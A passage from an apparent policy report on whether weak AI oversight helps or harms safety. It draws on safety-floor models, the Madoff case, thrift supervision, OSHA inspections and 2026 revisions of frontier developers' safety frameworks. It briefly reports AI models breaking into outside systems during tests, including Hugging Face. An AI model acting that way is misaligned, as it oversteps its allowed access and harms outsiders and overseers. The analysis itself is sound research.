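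Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. A general developer that invests nothing earns an amount equal to the floor, so switching raises its profit once the floor exceeds 0.75. The specialist can make a profit alone as long as the floor is below 1.0, and a floor above 1.0 cannot reduce safety if everyone obeys it. The proof in Laufer and colleagues gives the same range. When the general developer's best way to exploit the rule is to invest nothing, the rule backfires if the floor is below the unregulated level by less than *d × r/(4c₀)*, which is 0.25 here.

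The table shows what other floors do in the same example.

| Floor on general developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
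| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With these cost functions, some floor backfires whenever the two companies share revenue, however they split it. The range is narrower when the general developer's share is small, running only from 0.9 to 1.0 at *d* = 0.2. The effect persists if the companies renegotiate their shares after they learn of the rule, although the drop in the paper's example is slight, from 0.5 to 0.49. The paper also models companies that invest in performance as well as safety. A later revision by Laufer and colleagues proves that some floor backfires in that version too, whenever the market alone would make both companies invest in both. The effect depends on modelling choices, since *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not find it.

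### Binding both companies

The last row of the table shows the paper's more hopeful result. Floors of 1.0 and 2.0 double final safety and raise both companies' profits by a third. The companies could not reach this outcome by a simple promise, because once the general developer had invested 1.0, the specialist could earn 1.25 instead of 1.00 by stopping at 1.5, leaving the general developer with 0.5. A rule that binds both lets each invest without fear that the other will hold back.

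Even a lenient rule for the general developer can prevent backfiring. When the specialist's floor is 0.8, any floor above about 0.22 for the general developer makes shirking less profitable than investing the usual 0.5. Laufer and colleagues also find no backfiring when a rule applies only to the general developer.

This is fairly good news for frontier AI laws, because SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both cover the company that trains the model. The warning applies to laws that regulate only the users of AI, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law of its kind in the world.

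### What the model leaves out

Safety matters in this model only because customers pay for it. Neither company's profit includes harm to outsiders, so the model leaves out catastrophes whose victims never bought the product. It also assumes that the specialist's safety work can replace the general developer's unit for unit. That may be realistic for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but much less so for a model that can help someone build a weapon. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that the downstream company cannot easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the base model. Where that is true, cuts to the general developer's safety work could do more damage than the example suggests. The analysis also concentrates on one general developer and one specialist, and leaves competition on either side to future work.

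The model's most important omission here is imperfect enforcement. It assumes penalties strict enough that everybody complies. Suppose instead that the specialist obeys the floor of 0.8 only with some probability, and otherwise acts as if there were no rule. Solving the example again with this change shows that the general developer cuts its investment only if that probability is above 80 percent. If it expects less compliance, it keeps investing 0.5 and final safety stays at 1.0.

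This kind of backfiring requires a low standard and a regulator that can enforce it. A regulator too weak to enforce anything is unlikely to cause it, unless companies overestimate its power. For example, if the general developer invests nothing because it trusts the regulator, and the specialist then ignores the rule, final safety is only 0.5.

### Do weak bodies give false assurance?

Customers and investors can make the same mistake. In the deterrence formula, oversight adds the expected penalty, *pF*, to the developer's own loss from a breach, *L*. But it may also lower *L* if customers stop asking questions because there is an official check. If it lowers *L* by more than *pF*, the developer spends less on safety than it would with no oversight.

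A weak body can easily fall on the wrong side of that line. With a $1 million sanction and a 5 percent chance of detection, *pF* is $50,000. If false assurance reduced an *L* of $200 million by a tenth, the developer in the earlier example would cut its safety spending from $69 million to $64 million. With a $1 billion sanction and a 50 percent chance of detection, the same reduction would hardly matter, and spending would rise to about $130 million.

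How much people relax is an empirical question, and the best-documented case comes from finance. Bernard Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined his business more than once. The SEC's inspector general later found that these examinations reassured hesitant investors and that Madoff cited them to win people over, according to a passage quoted in The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*. The SEC had also been warned. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* describes a December 2006 complaint alleging that Madoff's firm had mixed well over $10 billion of a client's assets with money it controlled, which the SEC chairman's office received again in March 2008.

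The SEC lacked competence in the Madoff case. Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* reports that the inspector general found no sign of corruption, only a failure to follow obvious leads. Many private firms with no power to demand information saw the same red flags and decided not to invest, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. Investors who did their own checks therefore did better than those who relied on the SEC. However, nobody knows how many of the reassured investors would have checked for themselves without the SEC. The case therefore shows that false assurance happens, but not that investors would have been safer with no regulator.

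People also tend to trust regulators without knowing what they do. In a survey of about 700 physicians, *Physicians' Trust in the FDA's Use of Product-Specific Pathways* found that roughly nine in ten were comfortable with how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ensures that generic drugs are safe and effective. Only 3 percent were very familiar with the approval process, and 26 percent were not familiar with it at all. When a question mentioned that the FDA requires fewer tests for some generics, 68 percent were comfortable. The FDA may well deserve this trust, but doctors who don't know what an agency checks would have trouble noticing if it started to check less.

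For AI, the evidence is mostly about audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA analysis software, discusses "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's Local Law 144 showing that an audit can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because the city agency in charge carried out inaccurate compliance reviews. These findings show that the assurance was poor, but the argument that weak oversight can be worse than none also requires evidence that someone believed the assurance, which they don't provide.

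A frontier developer could create the same problem by advertising that a government institute had tested its model while withholding the results. Because UK AISI keeps much of its work private, buyers would have little other information for judging the advertisement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which auditors state an assurance level to show how much confidence the audit deserves.

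Legislators may also see no need for more rules once some exist, which the essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls "regulation fatigue." The essay's brief literature review was inconclusive, and the most rigorous study it found, a 1983 meta-analysis of whether small requests lead people to accept larger ones, had mixed results. American states offer a little evidence against fatigue. After California passed a law based mainly on disclosure, Illinois adopted a similar one and added independent audits. But Illinois has a different legislature, so its law is weak evidence about whether California itself will go further.

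### Does paperwork displace safety work?

Reports and audits displace safety work, such as testing, if the safety budget is fixed or the same scarce experts have to do both jobs. If $5 million of paperwork came out of a fixed $69 million safety budget, the chance of a breach in the earlier example would rise from 25 to about 28 percent. Without these constraints, a fixed reporting cost doesn't change the best level of safety spending in the deterrence formula, because it adds the same amount to a developer's expenses whatever the developer spends on safety.

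*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed work at a company preparing for the EU's AI Act and describes three tasks in detail. Logging the system's actions fit what the developers already wanted to build. Telling users that they were dealing with an AI only documented existing practice. Technical documentation, however, was an additional burden. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate different relationships between compliance and development, so the tasks don't show how common each relationship is. But the differences between them show that the content of a rule matters, because a regulator that requires logs may get a useful safety tool as well as records.

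Much compliance text is also too short to displace other work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the descriptive cards that people publish with their work on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of 1,394 cards that mentioned the AI Act, 1,128 (81 percent) mostly stated who was responsible for compliance, not how anyone achieved it. A statement like that takes a minute to write, so the harm is closer to false assurance than to lost engineering time. The sample covered only English text up to early September 2026, about a month after transparency duties took effect, and publishers can comply without naming the act.

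The risk is probably greater with audits. *Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that safety audits can become a box-ticking exercise that wastes resources and creates a false sense of security. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that financial auditing can similarly become "ceremonial". No public figures seem to exist on how many hours frontier developers' safety staff spend on compliance, so nobody can say whether displacement at these companies is large.

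A disclosure law could also weaken companies' existing promises. According to *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, most frontier companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and a legal duty to follow them may lead companies to write frameworks that commit them to little. As with the low safety floor, this would happen only if companies expected someone to enforce the duty.

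### What a weak body can leave to a stronger one

The main counterargument is that weak oversight can be a step toward stronger oversight. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should create the means of making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves. One of her examples is a register of frontier models. A register by itself does little for safety, but a regulator that wants to inspect or restrict models later will need to know which ones exist and who has them. Testing bodies similarly train staff and develop methods that an enforcer could take over, provided the bodies don't come to serve the industry first.

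New York City's hiring law gives this reply some support. Because the law had put an agency in charge, the state comptroller had complaint files and compliance reviews to examine, and could list specific faults. The agency then committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But the audit came almost two and a half years after the law began, and the agency had still only promised to improve. That promise also depended on a second public body with the power to inspect the agency.

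## What happened in other industries when regulators gained or lost capacity?

Banks took more risks when a regulator lost its staff and fewer when it watched them more closely. Results in other industries are more mixed. In one well-known experiment, a regulator doubled its inspections and achieved very little.

The effect of regulatory capacity is hard to measure because regulators send more people where they expect trouble. A simple comparison would find the most inspectors at the worst firms, which would make inspections look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that US supervisors spent two to three times as many hours on the banks they rated riskiest as on highly rated ones. A convincing study therefore needs a change in oversight unrelated to the firms' behaviour, such as one caused by a lottery or an accident of geography.

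### A regulator that lost its supervisors

In September 1983, a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in five states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. These lenders, also called thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. The office moved within months of getting approval and offered employees meagre relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Most of the rest were clerical or junior staff, so two field supervisors had to cover almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

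*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the move as a natural experiment, an event that changed oversight for some firms almost at random. The official reason for the move was better transport links, and a government survey of the thrifts found no clear preference for or against it. Federally chartered thrifts across the country also continued to face the same rules. In the deterrence formula, the sanction *F* stayed roughly the same and the detection probability *p* fell.

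Examinations per thrift dropped by 28 percent, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days. Kandrac and Schlusche mainly measured the share of assets that thrifts held in commercial property, land development and construction, and certain subsidiaries. They calculated the change among the district's federally chartered thrifts between the end of 1981 and mid-1985, then subtracted the change among similar thrifts elsewhere to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts into much of this business, and few of their managers knew it well.

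| Measure | Estimated effect of losing the supervisors |
| --- | --- |
| Higher-risk property investments | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15 to 21 percent larger |
| Reported capital ratio | 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher |
| Capital ratio without accounting devices | About 1 percentage point lower |
| Odds of failure | About 30 percent higher |

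These thrifts' two capital ratios moved in opposite directions. Capital absorbs a lender's losses, and the thrifts inflated theirs by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. An official who read only their reports would have thought they were getting safer. This is worrying for laws like SB 53, which rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lost supervision caused roughly 24 extra thrift failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because it combines their estimates of extra risk with failure rates among thrifts in other districts. The understaffed office was also slow to close thrifts that were already in trouble. Thrifts that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have had less capital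 than the rules required a year before failing.

Falling oil prices probably don't explain the increase in risk-taking, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor, and leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Commercial banks in the same five states, which answered to other regulators, showed no increase in risky property lending, and it is difficult to think of a regional shock that would affect only thrifts.

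Supervisory capacity increased after the other eleven districts agreed, at the start of 1986, to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 level, and officials sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The thrifts stopped adding extra risk once the visitors arrived, even though the visitors knew nothing about the individual firms beforehand. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same overall conclusions.

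Thrifts had unusually good reasons to gamble because their capital was low, averaging about 3.5 percent of assets by the mid-1980s, and deposit insurance passed many of their losses on to the government. A company with more of its own money at stake might react less. But thrifts with more capital increased their risks just as much as those with less.

### Closer attention to large banks

Hirtle and colleagues studied what happens when supervisors pay a firm more attention than its size and riskiness would explain. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies through twelve regional districts whose boundaries date from 1913. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. A mid-sized bank can therefore rank among the largest in the St. Louis district, where the biggest bank had $26 billion in assets in 2014, but not in the New York district, where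 the biggest had $2.6 trillion.

The top five or so banks in a district received at least twice as many supervisory hours as their characteristics predicted, according to time records from 2006 to 2014. Hirtle and colleagues matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks had about 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of lending (a difference that was only marginally significant) and about 40 percent less volatile earnings. They grew as fast as the other banks and were as profitable. The gap in risk was widest in industry downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage to others.

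The two groups did not differ measurably in their formal capital ratios, so the extra attention seems to have improved things the main capital rules don't capture, such as the quality of lending. Supervisors may have achieved this by giving risk managers more influence inside the bank or by passing on good practice from other banks, but the study can't show which.

The study by Hirtle and colleagues has other limits. Bank failures were too rare in the sample to use as an outcome, so the researchers relied on warning signs such as bad loans. Matching may miss differences in local competition. The very largest banks were left out because there were no comparable banks to match them with.

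Other banking research is mostly consistent with this. Delis and colleagues found that banks became less risky after public enforcement actions, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how leniently regulators treated banks. More staff may let a regulator see more without making it stricter.

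### Do bigger budgets help?

For a while, the standard view in finance was that public enforcement hardly mattered. In 2006, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer compared countries by the legal powers of their securities regulators and found little connection between those powers and stock market development. The World Bank gave governments similar advice.

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, suspected that legal powers were a poor measure of what a regulator does, and found that two widely used indices of those powers did not correlate with each other. They measured regulators' staff relative to the country's population and their budgets relative to the economy. Countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more companies going public. Resources predicted these outcomes about as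 well as disclosure rules did, and better than formal powers did.

Jackson and Roe's finding is a useful warning against ranking oversight bodies by their statutes, but it is weak evidence about cause. A country with a big stock market has more investors demanding protection and more money to pay for it. Jackson and Roe think the causation probably runs both ways, and their results weaken when they limit the influence of a few unusual countries. Stock market size is also a poor measure of whether a particular firm obeys the law.

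*Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) addresses that question more directly. It tracked the SEC's budget from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that budget increases improved companies' compliance as well as raising the agency's own activity. The study covers only one agency, so it is hard to rule out that other changes over those six decades explain the result. Still, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) reports that later studies have also contradicted the 2006 finding.

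### Random inspections at work

Workplace safety offers rarer evidence, because inspectors chose some of their targets by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

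A much larger trial estimated a smaller effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had used a lottery to choose which especially dangerous workplaces to target for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. The selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

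The 3 percent estimate probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the workplaces selected for inspection never got one, while about a quarter of the others were inspected within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later analysis of the same programme, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. But the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3 percent estimate, which is a reason not to dismiss it. The inspections probably reduced injuries by between 3 and 9 percent.

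Inspections can still be good value. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the agency spent roughly $4,250 to prevent a serious injury. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with better targeting. Sending inspectors where a visit would prevent the most injuries would have worked best, but choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well.

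### When doubling inspections did little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random too. Compliance improved only slightly, which suggests that the number of visits was not the main influence on pollution.

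Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the extra visits to how the experiment allocated them. When officials chose which factories to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that a visit chosen by officials cuts pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate is less firm than the finding that extra visits had a weak effect, because it depends on the model, while the experiment measured that effect directly.

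This complicates the argument for random inspections in inspection-game theory. Random inspections stop a firm from predicting when it is safe to cheat, but they also ignore what officials know about which firms are likely to be cheating. Which effect is larger depends on how good the officials' information is. Duflo and colleagues judged the Indian regulator's information poor, even though using it clearly beat random choice, and concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

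Indian factories had to submit pollution reports from private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in an experiment, the reports became more truthful and the factories cut their pollution. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois could therefore do a lot or almost nothing, depending largely on what the auditor gains by being honest.

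### Fines and press releases

Inspections may also need to result in penalties to reduce violations. A 2005 study of American pollution control by Shimshack and Ward found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect. A 2011 review by Gray and Shimshack concluded that rigorous monitoring and enforcement was still the main reason many facilities complied with environmental rules. A 2017 draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* cites both papers and argues that such research had overlooked publicity.

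The evidence comes from a 2009 change at OSHA, which told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not announce the cutoff. Workplaces with fines just above it were otherwise much like those just below, so any difference in how their neighbours behaved afterwards should come from the publicity.

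After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector and within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations, and fewer serious accidents. An earlier study that Johnson cites estimated that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. *Regulation by Shaming*, the published version (Johnson, 2020), calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft put the number at "at least 40", so the ratio depends on how it is calculated. Either figure is significant because OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year.

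Publicity improved workplaces only where unions were strong. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), this is most likely because bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. Coverage in local newspapers also made the press releases more effective. In the deterrence formula, the press releases mainly raised *L*, the firm's own loss from a breach, and they could do so only where somebody could impose that loss.

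### What carries over to frontier AI

These studies measured the expected results of safety investment or its absence, such as fewer injuries or riskier loans, rather than the investment itself. A factory that fits a missing guardrail after an inspection has spent money on safety, but a bank can become safer at almost no cost by turning down bad borrowers. The studies are therefore evidence that oversight changes how companies behave, but only indirect evidence that it changes how much they spend on safety.

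All of the regulators in these studies also had some legal authority over the firms, or could call on someone who did. OSHA issued its press releases after fining firms. The thrift supervisors preferred to negotiate agreements, but officials in Washington could issue formal orders if a thrift refused. This research therefore cannot show what extra staff would achieve at UK AISI or its American counterpart, which have no similar authority to call on. It is more relevant to the EU AI Office, which has legal powers but few staff to use them.

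Of all the cases, the thrifts look most like frontier AI developers. They were growing fast in a business that was new to them, outsiders bore much of the loss when one failed, and oversight depended on a small number of specialists who could leave. An important difference is that everyone already knew which thrift assets were dangerous. Until 1980, federal rules had required thrifts to hold capital of 7 or 8 percent against commercial property and construction loans, compared with 3 percent against home mortgages. The visitors who arrived in 1986 could start work at once because they knew what a bad loan looked like. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed scale of risk like this, and often have to discover a danger before they can check for it.

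OSHA has to choose among some 8 million workplaces, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which ones it inspects. An AI oversight body could examine every frontier developer, but it would have to decide which dangers to look for and how deeply to look. As in the Indian result, doubling the number of tests would achieve little if the extra ones covered dangers that the testers had no reason to expect. Each press release would probably achieve less than OSHA's did, because OSHA's reached many neighbouring firms at once and a frontier developer has only a few rivals, although those rivals would almost certainly hear the news.

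Such studies would be very difficult to repeat for AI because serious harms are rare. Suppose serious incidents happen independently of one another, and better oversight cuts them by 9 percent, as in California. A study would need about 1,850 incidents in the comparison group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If oversight halved the number of incidents, the study would still need nearly 50. Waiting for that many catastrophes would be unacceptable, and there are too few developers to form a proper comparison group.

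Banking researchers faced a milder version of this problem and used warning signs instead of failures, which was reasonable because the link between the two is well established. Kandrac and Schlusche, for example, showed that thrifts with more construction loans later failed more often. For AI, a researcher could track how long a developer tests a model before release, or how many hours outside experts need to break the model's safeguards. But there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check these measures against, so a developer could improve on all of them without anyone knowing how much safer its models had become.

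## Has AI developers' safety investment risen or fallen with oversight?

OpenAI and Anthropic increased their visible safety work in the second half of 2026, a few months after both had weakened some of their written safety promises. Neither change closely follows the strength of oversight. Outsiders cannot tell whether total safety investment rose or fell, because there is no direct measure of it.

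### No public safety budget

No frontier developer seems to publish a safety budget. The most likely place to find one was Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on an earlier draft, puts operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Neither article gives a figure for safety spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but gave no number.

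One percent of Anthropic's computing bill for those six months is about $90 million, roughly what UK AISI spends in a year. A developer could move that much into or out of safety work without anyone outside the company noticing.

A published figure would also depend on what the company counted as safety spending. Developers train models to follow instructions partly for safety and partly because customers want software that does what they ask. Securing a model's weights against theft keeps them from hostile states and also protects the company's most valuable property.

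The largest safety expense may be revenue lost to delays, which would not appear in any budget. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so six weeks of sales are worth about $7.8 billion. If delaying a model by six weeks cost the company 5 percent of that, the delay would be a safety investment of almost $400 million. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

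### What researchers can measure instead

Staff numbers are the simplest substitute for a direct measure of safety investment. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved. They came mainly from model training and operation teams (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company had about 5,300 employees, so 100 people are roughly 2 percent of the total. Without knowing how many already worked on safety, outsiders can't tell whether the number grew by a tenth or doubled.

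Computing power is a better measure in principle, since safety researchers need it for experiments and compete with product teams for it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The two leaders of the team doing this research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. The pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would have shrunk to 2 percent of the total once the company's computing power had grown tenfold. No AI oversight body existed when OpenAI made the promise, and no outsider could check the figures.

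The number of safety papers a company publishes is an imperfect measure of its safety investment, because it leaves out research the company keeps secret, and a company may publish partly to attract recruits. Testing time is ambiguous too, because automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. NDTV reported that Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations after four of its models got into outside computer systems during tests. A researcher counting hours of testing would record this precaution as a cut in safety investment.

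A delayed release can be a visible and expensive sign of safety investment, but the developer may not have chosen the delay. In 2026 the US administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, Transformer reports. A company can also cite safety as the reason for a delay it needed anyway for technical reasons.

Independent assessments combine many such signs. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, according to the institute's two-page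 summary.

These grades are poor evidence about spending. The index lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblower policy. Each panel member also chooses how much weight to give each indicator, so small changes between editions mean little. Five of the eight companies in the previous edition had answered the survey for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), so a company's grade could change because it had told the panel more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a different reason to compare companies, arguing that if one publishes detailed danger thresholds or hires outside auditors, its rivals will find it harder to call that impractical.

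The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that transparency on the index improved at first and then declined. A company can spend more on safety while disclosing less about it, so this decline also doesn't show whether safety investment rose or fell.

Whether investment has risen also depends on what it is compared with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing, but more slowly than companies are deploying AI. A developer could double its safety budget and still have the risks grow faster than the spending meant to control them.

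### Oversight and company practice, side by side

The table lists the main changes in oversight alongside changes in what developers did. A dash means no major change in this record. The US testing center is listed as CAISI, its name until autumn 2026.

| Date | Oversight | Company practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin | — |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January | Anthropic introduces a separate compliance framework |
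| By June 2026 | CAISI loses its new director, then its freedom to publish model assessments | Five developers have published or updated fuller frameworks; four have weakened pledges to pause |
| August 2026 | The EU AI Office gains the power to fine | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| September 2026 | — | OpenAI stops training its strongest models for 11 days and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
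| November 2026 | — | Anthropic delays training its next model until January and moves over 100 staff |

CAISI shows the clearest loss of capacity in the table. In April the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Afterwards, the part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety work that outsiders can see increased, whereas the companies should have done less if developers adjusted their safety work to the center's strength.

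The EU's new powers fit the timing better. OpenAI announced its slowdown on 18 August, 16 days after the AI Office could first impose fines. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two other reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework. A company would rather credit its own caution than fear of a fine, but the AI Act had fixed the date of the fining powers long in advance, so a developer worried about them had no reason to wait until August and then stop training abruptly.

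Every major developer selling in Europe faces the same EU rules, so developers can't be compared the way the Texas thrifts were. The AI Safety Index calls it "dissonance" that the EU leads in regulation while Mistral, its top AI company, scored last. That contrast reveals little about enforcement, because the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the AI Office could fine anyone. The index also attributes the ratings of three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment, but one of them, DeepSeek, still failed.

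### More promises, and weaker ones

The laws have most visibly affected developers' safety documents. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's compliance framework dates from the month before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found that one of its promises follows the law's wording almost exactly. The company probably would not have written that document without the law.

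Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, covering 12 revisions and 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the commitment or how strongly it binds the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document.

Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research compared with the rate in 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the dates in the new version, but its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to continue enabling research and access by outsiders, including governments. The next version kept only a clause on outside evaluation, which left the decision to OpenAI.

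The 75 percent leaves out 173 new commitments. Together with the strengthened ones, they make about 250 improvements, slightly more than the 230 changes for the worse. The frameworks therefore grew while many of their older promises got weaker. A count can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses, since a new promise to publish a summary would hardly make up for a lost promise to stop training.

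Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own explanation of the revision. In revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes. They mentioned about half of these only in general terms. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

SB 53, which requires a developer to publish and justify material changes, doesn't seem to have helped yet. Companies did not clearly identify 60 percent of changes in the three explained revisions before 2026, and 67 percent in the five that followed. That difference could easily be due to chance, even if every change were independent of the others, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78 to 72 percent, which is also too small a drop to read much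 into.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other model runs checked the results, but no second person coded anything independently. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other models put the share of weakenings at 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent under Zhu's coding. Agreement was lower on how clearly companies had announced changes.

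This is a study of what companies promise, and it is harder to find out whether they keep those promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised audits.

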